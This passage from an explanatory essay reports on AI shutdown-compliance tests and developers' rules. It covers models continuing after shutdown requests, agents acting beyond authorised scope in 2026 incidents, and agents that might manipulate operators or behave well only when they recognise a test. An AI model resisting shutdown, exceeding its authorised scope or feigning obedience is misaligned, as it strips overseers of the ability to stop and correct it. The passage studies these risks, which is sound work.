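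Fable 5's rate on direct requests fell from 23.0% to 0% after the signature check was added, and Qwen's fell from 47.5% to 11.7%. These drops can't be attributed to the check alone, because the same instructions also told the models in advance that a shutdown request might come and how to respond. DeepSeek did slightly worse with the check.

A signature proves that somebody with the right key sent the request, but not that the person understood the situation. A system inclined to continue could accept the signature and still conclude that its operator was mistaken. Rob, the hotel-booking assistant, reasoned this way about Alice.

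### Developers' written rules

AI companies have begun to put obedience to shutdown in writing. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, report that Anthropic's published rules say its models must never resist being shut down. On September 14, 2026, Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct for its own models and invited the public to comment for six weeks. By their account, the draft sets four constraints. A model must never:

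- resist correction or shutdown
- expand its scope without authorisation
- adopt goals that nobody gave it
- hide its reasoning from human auditors.

The constraints on shutdown and on hidden reasoning resemble two of the conditions that Soares and colleagues set for a corrigible agent in 2015.

A company can use a rule of this kind to tell the public what it is aiming for, to train its models and to measure their behaviour. But writing the rule doesn't make a model follow it. Perez, and separately Rosenbacke and colleagues, describe incidents in 2026 in which AI agents from more than one developer acted outside the scope that people had authorised. Those incidents weren't refusals to shut down, but they show that a model's behaviour can differ from what its developer intended.

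The rule also has to define which messages count as a shutdown instruction. Fable 5, an Anthropic model, carried on after 23.0% of the direct requests that it could not verify. This could count as either a breach of the rule or a reasonable refusal to obey unverified text.

Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a rule for the model doesn't settle who controls the switch or who decides to use it. They want companies to report whether anyone has used the stop or tested it under independent observation, and to say so if nobody has. That standard would be more useful than the wording of the rule because it would require evidence that the whole arrangement works, including the people involved.

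### From current models to a superintelligence

Shutdown tests can show whether today's training produces models that reliably obey an instruction to stop once they receive it. So far, most of the tested models usually obey when the instruction is clear and they can check who sent it, but none of the seven models in ShutdownMod complied in every case.

Even a perfect score leaves room for rare failures. If a model really failed three times in every 1,000 runs, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 runs without a failure:

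0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05.

The perfect scores in the Gemini experiment rule out a failure rate much above 0.3% in that setting, but not one of 0.1%. A 0.1% failure rate would be good enough for a coding assistant, but it might not be for a system whose plan would cause a catastrophe if it failed to stop the first time.

More runs would narrow the range, but they wouldn't show how a system behaves when it can foresee the shutdown instruction and influence whether it comes. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would count as fully compliant in their tests. In Carey and Everitt's terms, ShutdownMod measures obedience but not vigilance. To test whether agents would prevent a shutdown, Biyani and colleagues suggest giving them some control over whether and when the request arrives, for example by putting the shutdown mechanism within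 the agents' reach, as Schlatter and colleagues did.

The models in ShutdownMod were also pursuing goals that people had given them, such as fixing a bug. The gardener has a bad objective that it won't give up, and a model that got such an objective from training might resist shutdown much harder than one that is only trying to submit its work. Biyani and colleagues propose testing models that researchers have deliberately trained to have bad goals.

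Some failures may disappear as models improve, since a more capable model should be less likely to select the wrong command or mistake a shutdown order for a deadline. Resistance that comes from good planning could instead increase as developers train models on longer tasks, as the commenter who disagreed with Rajamanoharan and Nanda expected. The overall failure rate could therefore fall for several years while the dangerous kind of failure became more likely. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that, after the incidents of 2026, a scientific panel set up by the United Nations warned that stopping an incident now gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems, and that safeguards may not hold once the systems can understand them and plan around them.

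A system might also behave well because it knows it is being tested. Palisade Research says that behaviour becomes a less reliable guide to a model's motives as models get better at recognising their situation. Biyani and colleagues measured part of this problem by having two other AI models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The average estimate was 0.975 for the Terminal-Bench transcripts, 0.788 for the SWE-chat ones and 0.807 for transcripts of real use, so the SWE-chat tests looked about as natural to these models as real use did. This is an improvement on the maths quiz, but a superintelligence would be much better at recognising a test.

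How much we can learn from a system passing shutdown tests depends on how reliably a deceptive system would recognise them. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a system is only pretending to be obedient, so that it obeys when it recognises a test and resists otherwise, while a truly obedient system always obeys. If the pretender recognises 99% of tests, its chance of passing 1,000 in a row is 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000. After 1,000 passes, we could lower our estimate from 10% to about one in 200,000. If it recognises 99.999% of tests, it has about a 99% chance of passing all 1,000, and the same record should lower our estimate only to 9.9%.
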